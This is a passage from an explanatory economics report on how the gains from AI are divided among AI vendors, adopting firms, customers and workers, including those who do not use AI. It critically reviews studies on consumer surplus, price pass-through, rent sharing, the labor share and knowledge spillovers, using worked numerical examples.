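| Monopoly | Monopoly | $4 | $2 | A seventh |

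In the last row, the vendor gets four-sevenths of the gain and the accounting firm gets two-sevenths.

The result is the same wherever in the chain the saving begins. If AI instead saves a monopoly accounting firm $8 of labor per client, a monopoly vendor raises its price by $4, and the firm cuts its fee by the same $2. The vendor ends up with most of the gain, even though the saving occurred at the accounting firm.

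### What innovators kept in the past

Historical evidence suggests that sellers rarely keep this much for long. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in US business had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the analysis to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

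Imitation makes the figure less surprising. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year for 20 years, a total of $2,000. The innovator keeps $10 in the first year, and rivals reduce that amount by a fifth each year afterward. The innovator then collects about $49, or 2.5% of the total. Even if it kept the whole $100 in the first year, the same rate of decline would leave it with only about a quarter of the total.

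Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century and all kinds of innovation, so it applies to AI only if rivals catch up with AI vendors about as quickly as they did with earlier innovators. So far they seem to. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, which would be hard to explain if vendors had little competition. But a few companies could still keep far more than the 2.2% average.

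In *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, Bresnahan (1986) studied a case closer to AI, in which banks, insurers and other financial firms bought mainframe computers. Nobody had a good measure of what these firms produced, so Bresnahan inferred the gain from how much computing they bought as it got cheaper. A firm that buys one more unit at $6 must expect it to be worth at least $6.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that banks buy 100 units of computing when the price is $10 and 500 when it is $2, and that demand is a straight line between these points. They spend $1,000 either way. When the price falls, they save $8 on each of the first 100 units, a gain of $800. The other 400 units are worth an average of $4 more to them than the price, a gain of $1,600. The total gain is $2,400, and none of it appears in the computer makers' revenue. Bresnahan found that the actual gain was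 very large and that computer makers did not capture it.

The method works best when the buyers, here banks, compete, because competition makes a bank's willingness to pay reflect what its customers will get. But a bank that buys computers mainly to lure customers from other banks may pay a lot for them even if customers as a group gain nothing. Applying the method to AI would also require a reliable price for a unit of AI, and existing estimates differ widely.

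### Asking people what AI is worth to them

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, took a more direct approach by surveying about 1,500 US users of generative AI in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. Each person answered one question about whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

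The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answers measure consumer surplus, not the full value of AI, because people who give up a product also stop paying for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a tool worth $50 a month to them should accept any offer above $30 to give it up for a month.

A single answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below one amount. To estimate the whole range of values, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve to everyone's answers:

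share who accept = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × ln(offer)))

They chose α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer, up to $500. For example, if 29% of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the mean.

The total for a year is then:

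consumer surplus = mean value per month × number of users × 12

July 2025: $98 × 98.78 million × 12 = $116.2 billion

March 2026: $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

In a third survey, in July 2026, the total reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came entirely from growth in the number of users. People who start using AI late may value it less.

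Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the 2025 consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion worldwide. The March estimate for the United States alone is about 12 times as large.

### How solid is the $172 billion?

Most users value AI at far less than the mean of $124.50 a month. The median in March 2026 was $11.40. If everyone valued AI at the median, the total value would be about $16 billion a year, roughly the same as the revenue.

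The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, because a total has to include the people who value AI most, but it depends heavily on a minority. The published mean and median imply that about 29% of users would refuse $100, and that about 70% of the mean comes from the part of the curve between $100 and $500. The true mean could be higher, because the researchers count nothing above $500 and 12% of people refused that much. But the fitted curve implies that about 17% would refuse $500, so it may overstate values just below that amount.

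The answers were also hypothetical. Nobody had to give up AI, and nobody lost money by turning down $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the growth more reliable than the level. They could check the level by carrying out the offer for some randomly chosen respondents, paying them and blocking their accounts for a month. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so a survey that asked users what they would pay might give a much lower figure.

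Substitutes matter because the survey question is about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $100 to go without all of them might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT and use Gemini instead. The survey has some evidence of this. After adjusting for other differences, people who used several tools did not value AI more than those who used one, and values did not differ detectably between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $172 billion is therefore the value of having AI tools at all, and no single vendor could charge for more than a small part of it while customers can easily switch to another.

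Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, which raises a different problem. A freelance translator might refuse $500 to give up AI because she would lose clients to translators who still had it. If all translators gave it up together, each would lose less. Adding up individual answers counts each person's advantage over rivals as a gain for everyone.

Even if these problems meant that the true surplus was only a quarter of the estimate, it would be about $43 billion, three times the worldwide revenue. People who use chatbots directly have therefore probably kept most of the gain so far. But low prices may not last if vendors are charging less than their costs to attract users. The surveys also leave out what businesses gain from AI and whether their customers get any of that gain.

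### When the AI vendor has market power

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country whose businesses buy AI from a single foreign vendor, so the vendor's profits leave the country. They argue that the model is also a reasonable approximation when the vendor is domestic but few people share in its profits. In the model, one industry can use AI to replace its less skilled workers, who then have to find jobs in another industry, where their arrival pushes down pay.

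Athey and Scott Morton show that market power can then do these workers what they call "double harm". Suppose a worker earned $100 a day before AI and spends half of it on goods that firms now make with AI:

| | Pay | Price of AI-made goods | Living costs | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | – | – | – |
| AI is cheap | $85 | −20% | −10% | about −6% |
| Vendor raises its price | $85 | −4% | −2% | about −13% |

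These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the model. When AI is cheap, the worker loses a better-paid job, and lower prices make up for only part of the loss. If the vendor then raises its price, most of the price cut disappears, but the worker doesn't get the old job back. In standard trade models, a higher price for a machine helps the people it replaced, because firms hire some of them again. In this model, firms automate the work either completely or not at all, so a moderate price rise doesn't change whom they hire.

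The vendor can raise its price only until firms would do better by going back to human workers. The fall in wages lowers that limit. Within it, the vendor can charge two kinds of fee. A fee for each use raises the price of every product made with AI, while a fixed fee for access means fewer firms can afford to enter the market, which leaves customers with less choice. If a regulator caps only one of the fees, the vendor raises the other.

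The double harm occurs only if people spend a fairly large share of their income on AI-made goods and displaced workers can't find work where they are nearly as productive. In some versions of the model, higher AI prices leave these workers better off. Athey and Scott Morton don't estimate how likely any of this is, and they note that open models and competitors that catch up quickly could keep prices down. The model is best read as a warning about what could happen if competition between vendors weakened, a possibility the chatbot surveys can't rule out.

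### Large firms, small firms and margins

Firms that use AI might keep the gain even if AI vendors compete. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms adopt first because they can spread that cost over more sales. As AI improves, they use more of it and take business from smaller rivals. Later, AI becomes cheap enough for the smaller firms to adopt too, and they win back some of that business.

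In the model, concentration, measured by the share of sales that goes to the largest tenth of firms, therefore rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then falls. Firooz and colleagues put US adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

Margins don't necessarily fall when concentration does. In the model, a firm's customers become less sensitive to price as the firm grows, so a firm of average size charges about 16% above cost and one that sells twice as much charges about 20%. When AI lowers an adopter's costs, the firm grows and raises its markup, so it passes only part of the saving on to customers. The average markup keeps rising if adoption spreads because AI gets better and cheaper, but if adoption spreads because AI gets easier to set up, the average markup eventually falls as more small firms adopt it.

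They also compared US industries, using the share of job postings that ask for AI skills as a measure of adoption. The figures show how outcomes changed in industries where that share grew one standard deviation more:

| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points, not significant |
| Average markup | +5.2%, weakly significant | +4.2% |

The changing link with concentration fits the model, but the AI that firms used earlier was also a different technology, which might explain the change. The markup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Firooz and colleagues divide sales by the cost of goods sold, which includes production workers' wages but typically leaves out much of what a firm spends on software and research. If a firm with sales of $100 and production costs of $60 replaces $10 of production wages with $10 of software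 recorded as overhead, its measured markup rises from 67% to 100% even though its profit stays the same.

AI may also help firms set higher prices. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) found in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* that larger firms are more likely to adopt AI for pricing, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated two sellers using algorithms that learned to set prices. After their costs fell, one cut its price by 56% of the saving and the other by 44%. The simulation tested only one size of cost cut and doesn't show that the algorithms were colluding, but it suggests that sellers using automated pricing may not pass on savings in full.

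### What has happened to prices

The most direct evidence comes from Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, who work at the agency that produces the US national accounts. They compared the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest:

| | Yearly price growth before 2022 | Yearly price growth in 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
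| Industries that use AI most | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

Prices in the AI-intensive industries thus grew 2.3 points a year more slowly than the comparison predicts. Over the same two years, capital's share of sales in these industries rose relative to other industries and labor's share fell, so sellers may have gained as well as customers.

It is hard to attribute much of the 2.3 points to AI. Few firms used generative AI in 2022 and 2023, and the estimate relies on just 22 observations of AI-intensive industries. Energy and materials prices also rose sharply in those years. Materials make up about 4% of sales in the AI-intensive industries and 24% in the others, so prices would probably have risen more slowly in the first group even without AI. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference.

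Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, found the opposite. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in US industries whose work is more exposed to AI. The paper measures exposure to AI instead of reported use, and it uses different prices. Either difference might explain the conflict. Abo-Zaid suggests that adopting AI raises costs at first because firms need computing power and energy and have to reorganize. But wages or demand may also have grown faster in exposed industries for other reasons. Abo-Zaid also cites a study by Borowski and colleagues that found lower producer-price inflation in European industries where more firms used AI.

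None of these studies measures pass-through, because none of them compares the fall in a product's price with the fall in its cost.

### Data that would settle the question

In the accounting example, AI saved $100 per client after covering the vendor's costs, and every dollar went to someone:

saving = fall in fee + rise in firm's profit + vendor's profit + rise in workers' pay

To apply this equation to real firms, researchers would need records of fees, costs, AI bills and pay from firms before and after they adopted AI, and from similar firms that had not. They would also need vendors' costs of providing the service, which vendors rarely disclose by product. Highfill and Samuels call for two of the missing measures: each industry's spending on AI and a price index that adjusts for changes in AI quality.

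The fees being compared would have to be for identical work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which models legal services, shows that a firm's average rate can rise simply because its mix of work changes. Suppose a law firm bills 50 hours of routine work at $300 an hour and 50 hours of complex work at $700, for an average of $500. If AI takes over 40 of the routine hours, the average rises to $633 although neither rate has changed.

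The records would need to cover several years, since Nordhaus attributes low profits to rivals catching up gradually. If customers keep the gain, fees should eventually fall by about as much as costs, and the margins of both the firms and their AI vendors should return to normal. If sellers keep it, costs should fall while the firms' margins, the vendors' margins, or both stay high. Comparing markets where firms can choose among several AI vendors with markets where they depend on one would be most informative, because the two sides predict different results only when competition is weak.

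## How much reaches workers, including those who do not use AI?

When economists divide up a firm's saving from AI, the only workers they count are the ones at that firm. But AI can affect any worker's living standard by three routes. An employer may share its gain with its staff, other employers may want a person's skills more or less than before, and the things people buy may get cheaper. An example with invented yearly amounts shows how the routes can add up:

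| | Office clerk who uses AI | Hairdresser who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the employer's gain | +$300 | $0 |
| Change in demand for their skills | −$1,200 | +$800 |
| Cheaper purchases | +$350 | +$350 |
| **Total** | **−$550** | **+$1,150** |

A study that compared this clerk with clerks who don't use AI would find a $300 gain but miss the fall in demand that affects all clerks. This is partly why studies of pay records find little benefit to AI users so far, while some general-equilibrium models predict large gains, including for people who never use AI.

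### A share of the employer's gain

A firm that earns more than it needs to stay in business may pay some of the surplus to its workers, which economists call *rent sharing*. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019) measured this by comparing firms whose first patent application the US patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose application it initially rejected. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (wages plus profits before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers got 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

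People who had worked at the firm since the year it applied got about 61 cents, while the pay of new hires did not change. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms pay to keep people who are expensive to replace, and estimate that replacing one costs roughly a year of a new hire's earnings.

The 30-cent figure for patents may not apply to AI. A patent stops rivals from using an invention, but rivals can buy the same AI, so competition may eliminate the surplus before staff can bargain for any of it. The fast progress of new support agents with an AI assistant suggests that AI can also make experienced workers easier to replace.

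The best evidence on AI itself comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to government records of monthly pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release.

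Users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT came out. After adjusting for it, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay and ruled out an average effect above 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or in any single occupation.

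The records can't rule out that workers got 30 cents for every dollar's worth of time they saved, because a 3% saving would then raise their pay by only 0.9%, which is below the 2% limit. Workers' own answers suggest that they got much less. Almost 98% of users said AI had not affected their earnings, and the average reported effect was 0.05% where employers did not encourage AI and 0.19% where they did. Dividing these averages by 3% suggests that workers received roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the time they saved. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated 3% to 7%. At those rates, someone who earns $60,000 a year and saves $1,800 worth of time would get between $54 and $126 more in pay that year.

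These percentages are accurate only if workers correctly estimate how much time they save, and the programmers in METR's trial did not. If the Danish workers save less than 3% of their time, the gain is smaller than estimated, but they keep a larger share of it.

Makridis and Johnston argue that Danish pay is unusually rigid because about 82% of workers have collective agreements. But this can't be the main reason pay didn't rise, because only about a fifth of covered workers in the 11 occupations have centrally set pay. Software developers mostly negotiate their own pay, and it didn't rise either. Some AI users may also be gaining in ways that don't show up in pay records, such as easier or more interesting work.

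AI also changed the work of some people who don't use it. About 4% of non-users reported new workloads because of AI. Among teachers, 10% did, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of chatbots. Since 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings, few seem to have earned more for the extra work.

The one clear difference between AI users and non-users in the Danish records is that users have been more likely to change occupation since ChatGPT's release. Earnings of the users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But most of those other workers stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would be fairer.

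US evidence looks more positive. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Danish result, because comparing users with non-users in the same occupation would miss a raise that both groups got.

### Why a hairdresser's pay can rise

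AI can change workers' pay by changing demand for their skills, even if it isn't used in their jobs. Suppose hairdressers and office workers both earn $30 an hour. A haircut takes half an hour, so it costs the salon $15 in wages. AI then makes office workers more productive, and employers competing for them raise their pay to $33. Some hairdressers leave for office jobs and fewer young people train as hairdressers, until salons pay $33 too. The labor cost of a haircut rises to $16.50, although a haircut still takes half an hour.

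This is the *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol. The same process causes the cost disease that shifts spending toward slow-growing industries. It raises hairdressers' pay and makes haircuts more expensive. If haircuts and similar services make up a fifth of household spending, their prices rise by 10%, and other prices stay the same, the cost of living rises by 2%. A hairdresser whose pay rises by 10% can then buy about 8% more.

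The effect depends on AI raising pay in office jobs. If AI replaces office workers instead, some of them may become hairdressers. With 10% more hairdressers and the same total spending on haircuts, each would earn about 9% less. The effect also depends on customers accepting the higher price and on people being able to change jobs. Makridis and Johnston found that AI exposure raised employment mainly in states where people changed jobs often before AI arrived. In low-turnover states, it had essentially no effect on employment and a smaller effect on wages. This is consistent with the effect depending on people being able to change jobs, though the two groups of states may differ in other ways.

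### Two models that disagree about who loses

The small model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* has three groups of workers. Assume that they are equal in size and equally important to production, and that only those whose work complements AI can build it. Each group's pay is then:

AI builders' pay = GDP × (⅓ + AI's share of GDP)

unaffected workers' pay = GDP × ⅓

replaceable workers' pay = GDP × (⅓ − AI's share of GDP)

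When AI becomes twice as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, firms spend a ninth of GDP on it and GDP is 4% higher. The average wage also rises by 4%, but the three groups fare very differently:

| Group | Change in pay |
|---|---|
| AI builders | +39% |
| Workers whose jobs AI doesn't directly affect | +4% |
| Replaceable workers | −31% |

Replaceable workers lose because AI is a perfect substitute for them, so no firm will pay them more than it would pay for AI that does the same work. In another version of the model, they can also help to build AI. Their pay then stops falling once they have all moved into that work, and rises with GDP after that. With the same group sizes, and with half of AI-building work open to them, their pay would return to its starting level only when AI was about ten times as productive as at the start.

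The gap between AI builders and replaceable workers depends on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining therefore helps the people who switch but doesn't narrow the gap for those who stay. Taxes could compensate those who stay. In the example, a 22% tax on builders' pay would return replaceable workers to their old income and leave builders 8% better off, assuming the tax doesn't change how much anyone works.

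In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) predict nearly the opposite for less skilled workers. They used Americans' career histories to estimate how five kinds of skill affect people's productivity at different tasks. They then modeled AI as speeding up some tasks, taking over others, and reducing the skill needed for some.

In the moderate scenario, average pay is 28% higher in the long run. Low earners gain most, and people at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing. If someone at the 90th percentile used to earn five times as much as someone at the 10th, they would now earn 3.8 times as much. Faster work adds about 22% to average pay, and automation adds about 8%. Making tasks easier lowers average pay by about 3%, because people learn less from undemanding work, but it causes the whole fall in inequality by opening well-paid jobs to more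 people. The occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones where relative pay falls most.

The two models conflict mainly because they assume AI takes over different amounts of a job. In the first, AI competes for everything that replaceable workers do outside AI development. In the second, AI does some tasks and people do the rest, which become more valuable because tasks within a job are complements. The large gains of inexperienced support agents fit the second model better, but those gains are in output rather than pay. Althoff and Reichardt assume that competition makes employers pay workers for everything they add, and Danish pay records show little sign of this so far.

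The 28% figure also depends on the assumption that everyone adopts AI at no cost. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, based on how slowly less skilled workers have taken up AI, the average gain shrinks to 0.3%, but inequality still falls by 15%. Their finding that inequality falls is therefore much more robust than their estimate of the average gain.

### Testing the 29% estimate

For the United States, Makridis and Johnston estimated that workers have received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output due to AI. In their data, one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised an industry's output by about 10% and its total wages by 4.8%. They take wages to be about 60% of output, so:

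workers' share of the extra output = 60% × 4.8% / 10% = 29%

Employment rose by 3.9%, which makes it possible to split the extra wages. For an industry with $100 of output:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $110 | +$10 |
| Wages | $60 | $62.88 | +$2.88 |
| – Original number of workers | $60 | $60.52 | +$0.52 |
| – Added workers | $0 | $2.36 | +$2.36 |
| Income of owners and lenders | $40 | $47.12 | +$7.12 |

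Makridis and Johnston also report that the labor share (the part of income paid to workers) fell by five percentage points. But on these figures it fell from 60% to 57.2%, a drop of about 3 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

Workers' 29% share is sensitive to the output estimate. Using the 7% estimate from Johnston and Makridis's working paper instead of 10%, with the same effect on wages, would raise the share to 41%. But the two output estimates may cover different periods, in which case the matching wage effect would differ too.

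A bigger problem is that most of the 29 cents doesn't measure how much better off workers are. About 24 cents is the pay of added workers, many of whom would have had jobs elsewhere. Their gain is only the difference between their new pay and what they would otherwise have earned. Higher pay for the original number of workers is the other 5 cents. The 29 cents also can't be compared directly with the 30 cents from patents, which is based on pay per worker and surplus per worker. The same calculation here gives about 9 cents.

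This split assumes that the added workers earn the same as everyone else. If they earn less, existing staff got a larger raise than the table shows. The error is probably small, because Makridis and Johnston found in separate data on individuals that hourly wages rose by 1.0% to 1.1%, close to the table's 0.9% rise in pay per worker.

Some of the other 71 cents replaces worn-out equipment, so not all of it is profit. The estimate leaves out customers and workers in other industries, and it includes early growth that AI may not have caused.

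### The record-low labor share

The share of US income that goes to workers fell to a record low in 2026. In June, *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reported that it was 54.1%, down from 55.3% a year earlier and an average of 61.7% in the 1990s. In September, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since 1947.

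The drop between the two reports is as large as the drop over the whole previous year, so part of it probably comes from a data revision or a different series. Levels vary considerably between series, so changes within one series are more reliable than comparisons across two. For example, Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, put the share at 67.8% in 1987, while Scheid gives an average of 62.4% for the 1980s.

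Most of the fall came before many firms used AI. In the series Scheid uses, the share fell 7.6 points from its 1990s average, 6.4 of them before the latest year. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the divergence between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. He attributed them to older automation, cost cutting and capital spending.

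Economists at the New York Fed found that the labor share has fallen within industries since the pandemic, much as it did after earlier recessions. One of them told Scheid that it seemed to be falling in all industries. AI can't easily explain such a broad decline, because some industries barely use it, but it could explain some of the most recent drop. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, argued that companies are spending heavily on AI equipment and that most of the returns go to shareholders.

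A falling labor share doesn't have to mean falling pay, because:

average pay = labor share × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 60%, average pay is $60,000. If output per worker then rises by 10% and the labor share falls to 57%, average pay rises to $62,700. Average pay would fall only if the labor share dropped below 54.5%. But pay did not keep up in 2026. Daco described US compensation in the second quarter as flat or slightly down after inflation.

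Autor and Kausik argue that automation which lowers the labor share usually raises wages, because it increases output by more than it reduces workers' share. They estimate that the falling share produced 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too if the share falls because firms gain market power.

The 16% is also doubtful because the results of the formula behind it depend on the units used for capital. In its simplest version, output per hour is a constant × capital per hour^(1 − labor share). If capital per hour is $200 and the constant stays the same, cutting the labor share by one percentage point raises output per hour by 5.4%, but it lowers output per hour by 1.6% if we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars. The basic point about pay and the labor share doesn't depend on this formula.

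Workers may also get some of the income that goes to owners, through shares and pensions. A 10% rise in share prices adds $5,000 to a $50,000 retirement account. That is a lot for someone who earns $60,000, but it is a one-time gain, whereas a raise adds to their pay every year. Workers without savings get nothing. If a pension promises a fixed income, the gain may go to the employer or taxpayers who fund it. Autor and Kausik note that because ownership is uneven, a lower labor share increases inequality even when average pay rises. They mention Norway as an exception among resource-rich countries, because it invests its oil profits in a public fund that probably benefits most citizens.

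### What linked data would settle

The Danish records come closest to the data researchers need, but Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' finances only up to 2022. They could see whether AI users' pay rose, but not whether their employers had gained anything to share. A better dataset would combine each firm's profits and value added, logs of who uses AI and how much, and each worker's pay, even after they change employers.

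Researchers would also need firms to get AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for example because a software vendor switches on its AI features region by region. The three routes would then leave different patterns:

| How workers gain | Pay at firms with AI, compared with nearby firms without it | Pay at nearby firms without AI, compared with regions still waiting for it |
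|---|---|---|
| Employers share their gain | Rises, mostly for long-standing staff | Little change |
| Other employers want their skills more | Little difference | Rises, including for new hires |
| Goods get cheaper | No difference | No difference |

For the first route, researchers could divide the rise in pay by the rise in surplus per worker, as Kline and colleagues did for patents. The second would take longer to measure, because people need time to change jobs. For the third, researchers would have to estimate how much AI lowered the price of each product and combine that with records of what different workers buy. They couldn't measure it from pay records, or by comparing prices between regions when goods sell nationwide.

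## How large are the spillovers that nobody pays for?

Records of fees, profits and pay don't always show where a gain began. If a bookkeeper saves $10 per client by using another firm's checklist, the saving shows up in the bookkeeper's profit, but no payment links that profit to the firm whose staff wrote the checklist. Economists call this kind of unpaid benefit a *knowledge spillover*. It could be far larger than the original gain, because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

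Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure because other firms learn from a firm's research but may also lose customers to its better products. If a company learns something worth $50 from a competitor and loses $50 of profit to it, its total profit stays the same, so the spillover doesn't show up there.

### Ideas gained and customers lost

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms are in technology and in products. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in products if they sell in the same industries. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

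Suppose a maker of dictation software and a maker of hearing aids each have half their patents in speech processing, and their other patents are in different fields. Their closeness in technology is 0.5. They sell to different customers, so their closeness in products is 0. The software maker can therefore learn from the hearing-aid maker's research without losing any sales to it.

For each firm, the researchers then calculated two totals:

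useful research = sum over other firms of (closeness in technology × research stock)

rivals' research = sum over other firms of (closeness in products × research stock)

A firm's research stock is what it has built up from past spending on research. If the hearing-aid maker has a research stock of $200 million, that adds $100 million to the software maker's total for useful research and nothing to the software maker's total for rivals' research. When useful research grew, firms became more productive and their market value rose. When rivals' research grew, firms' market value fell but their productivity did not change, as you would expect if they were only losing customers.

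In the original data, an extra $1 of research stock raised the firm's own output by about 21 cents a year and total output by 55 cents. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms. Their formulas allow us to split the new figures:

| Yearly output from $1 more research stock | To the firm | To the whole economy |
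|---|---|---|
| The firm's own productivity | 3.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Sales taken from rivals | 10.1¢ | 0¢ |
| Other firms' productivity | 0¢ | 54.2¢ |
| **Total** | **13.6¢** | **57.7¢** |

About three-quarters of the firm's own return comes from its rivals. This estimate assumes that half of the fall in rivals' market value reflects lost output and the rest reflects lower prices. The firm's return would be 23.7 cents if the whole fall reflected lost output and 3.5 cents if none of it did. The return to the whole economy would be 57.7 cents either way.

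These figures describe research by listed companies with patents, so they may be a reasonable guide to companies that develop AI. An accounting firm that only buys AI software does no research, and others may learn little from it.

### Knowledge that changes employers

People who have worked with AI at one firm can take what they know to another. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used job histories from 2010 to 2023 to find out where 3,502 listed US companies hired their AI workers. In words, their main equation is:

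sales = effect of materials and equipment + effect of AI staff + effect of other staff + effect of former employers' AI intensity + industry and year effects

Former employers' AI intensity is the average share of AI workers at the firms that the AI hires came from. If three hires come from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI and one comes from a firm where 6% do, the average is 3%.

Wang and colleagues put the spillover's contribution at about 0.5%. Because all the quantities are in logarithms, this means that 1% higher AI intensity at former employers goes with 0.005% higher sales, not that spillovers raise sales by 0.5%. Doubling the intensity goes with 0.35% higher sales, or about $27 million a year for the average company in the data.

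The estimated contribution of 0.5% is large given that AI workers made up only about 0.2% of all workers. Earlier studies found that information technology (IT) workers, who were about 2% of the workforce, contributed 2% to 3%. Relative to the size of its workforce, AI's contribution is therefore roughly twice as large. But it falls to 0.2% when Wang and colleagues also account for hiring of other IT workers, and is then no larger than the earlier IT estimates relative to workforce size.

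They also found that the benefit came mainly from hiring people from firms with flat hierarchies. However, they measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels would be rated much flatter than a startup with 20 employees and four levels, so the result may partly reflect the size of the former employer.

New employers seem to pay for at least part of this spillover, since AI workers who came from flatter firms got larger raises when they moved. If a hire's knowledge adds $50,000 a year to profit before wages, and the hire earns $40,000 a year more because of it, the new employer gains $10,000 a year. The former employer, which may have paid for the training, gets nothing.

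### Gains from other banks' AI

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, looked for spillovers between US banks with a *spatial model*, which lets each bank's results depend on those of connected banks. In the main version, banks are more closely connected the more similar they are in size. For return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets), the estimated equation is roughly:

bank's return = 0.64 × its return last quarter + 0.62 × similar banks' return − 0.29 × their return last quarter + 0.04 × its own AI adoption + 0.16 × similar banks' AI adoption + other factors

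If every bank adopts AI, each bank's return first rises by 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 percentage points. Higher returns at similar banks then raise each bank's return further, by 0.62 times as much, and this repeats with each new round of gains. The total is 0.20 / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.52 points. Kikuchi attributes 0.09 points of this to banks' own adoption and 0.43, more than 80%, to adoption by other banks.

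The average return on assets was 1.2%, so the model implies that universal adoption would raise banks' profits by more than 40%. That is hard to believe, especially because Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter in any quarter when its filings contain at least one term from a list that includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor" as well as "generative AI".

A different method in the same paper gives the opposite result for the effect of a bank's own adoption. Kikuchi compared ten adopters with a weighted average of other banks that had followed a similar path before 2023. By this estimate, adoption cut return on equity by 4.3 percentage points, whereas the spatial model shows a gain of 0.8 points. Kikuchi's explanation is that strong banks choose to adopt AI and then bear the setup costs. But when Kikuchi tracked adopters quarter by quarter, their returns rose in the quarter they adopted.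 The comparison also conflicts with the spillover result, because if adoption raised profits at similar banks, the comparison banks would have gained too.

Kikuchi also warns of a harmful spillover in which banks that rely on the same AI models all make the same mistake at once. The concern is reasonable, but the study has no data on which models the banks use.

### The reflection problem

Connected firms may do well together because something else affects all of them. The economist Charles Manski called a version of this difficulty the *reflection problem*. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which one moves the other, or whether something else moves both.

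Suppose a change in interest rates raises medium-sized banks' returns by 1 percentage point, and half of them spend some of the money on AI projects. Small banks' returns don't change, and none of them adopt AI. A researcher would see that where the share of peers using AI was 50 percentage points higher, banks' returns were 1 point higher. The researcher might conclude that adoption by all of a bank's peers raises its return by 2 points, even though the true spillover is zero.

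Kikuchi's model accounts for lasting differences between banks and for events that affect all banks equally, but it can't rule out that the estimated spillovers reflect events that mainly affect banks of one size. The 0.62 estimate for similar banks' returns is especially doubtful, since banks of similar size often make similar loans. If it reflected only shared events, universal adoption would add 0.20 points instead of 0.52. The 0.16 estimate for similar banks' adoption could also come from shared events. When Kikuchi defines connected banks as those with nearby headquarters, the estimated spillovers are less than 1.5 standard errors from zero, although Kikuchi marks them as statistically significant.

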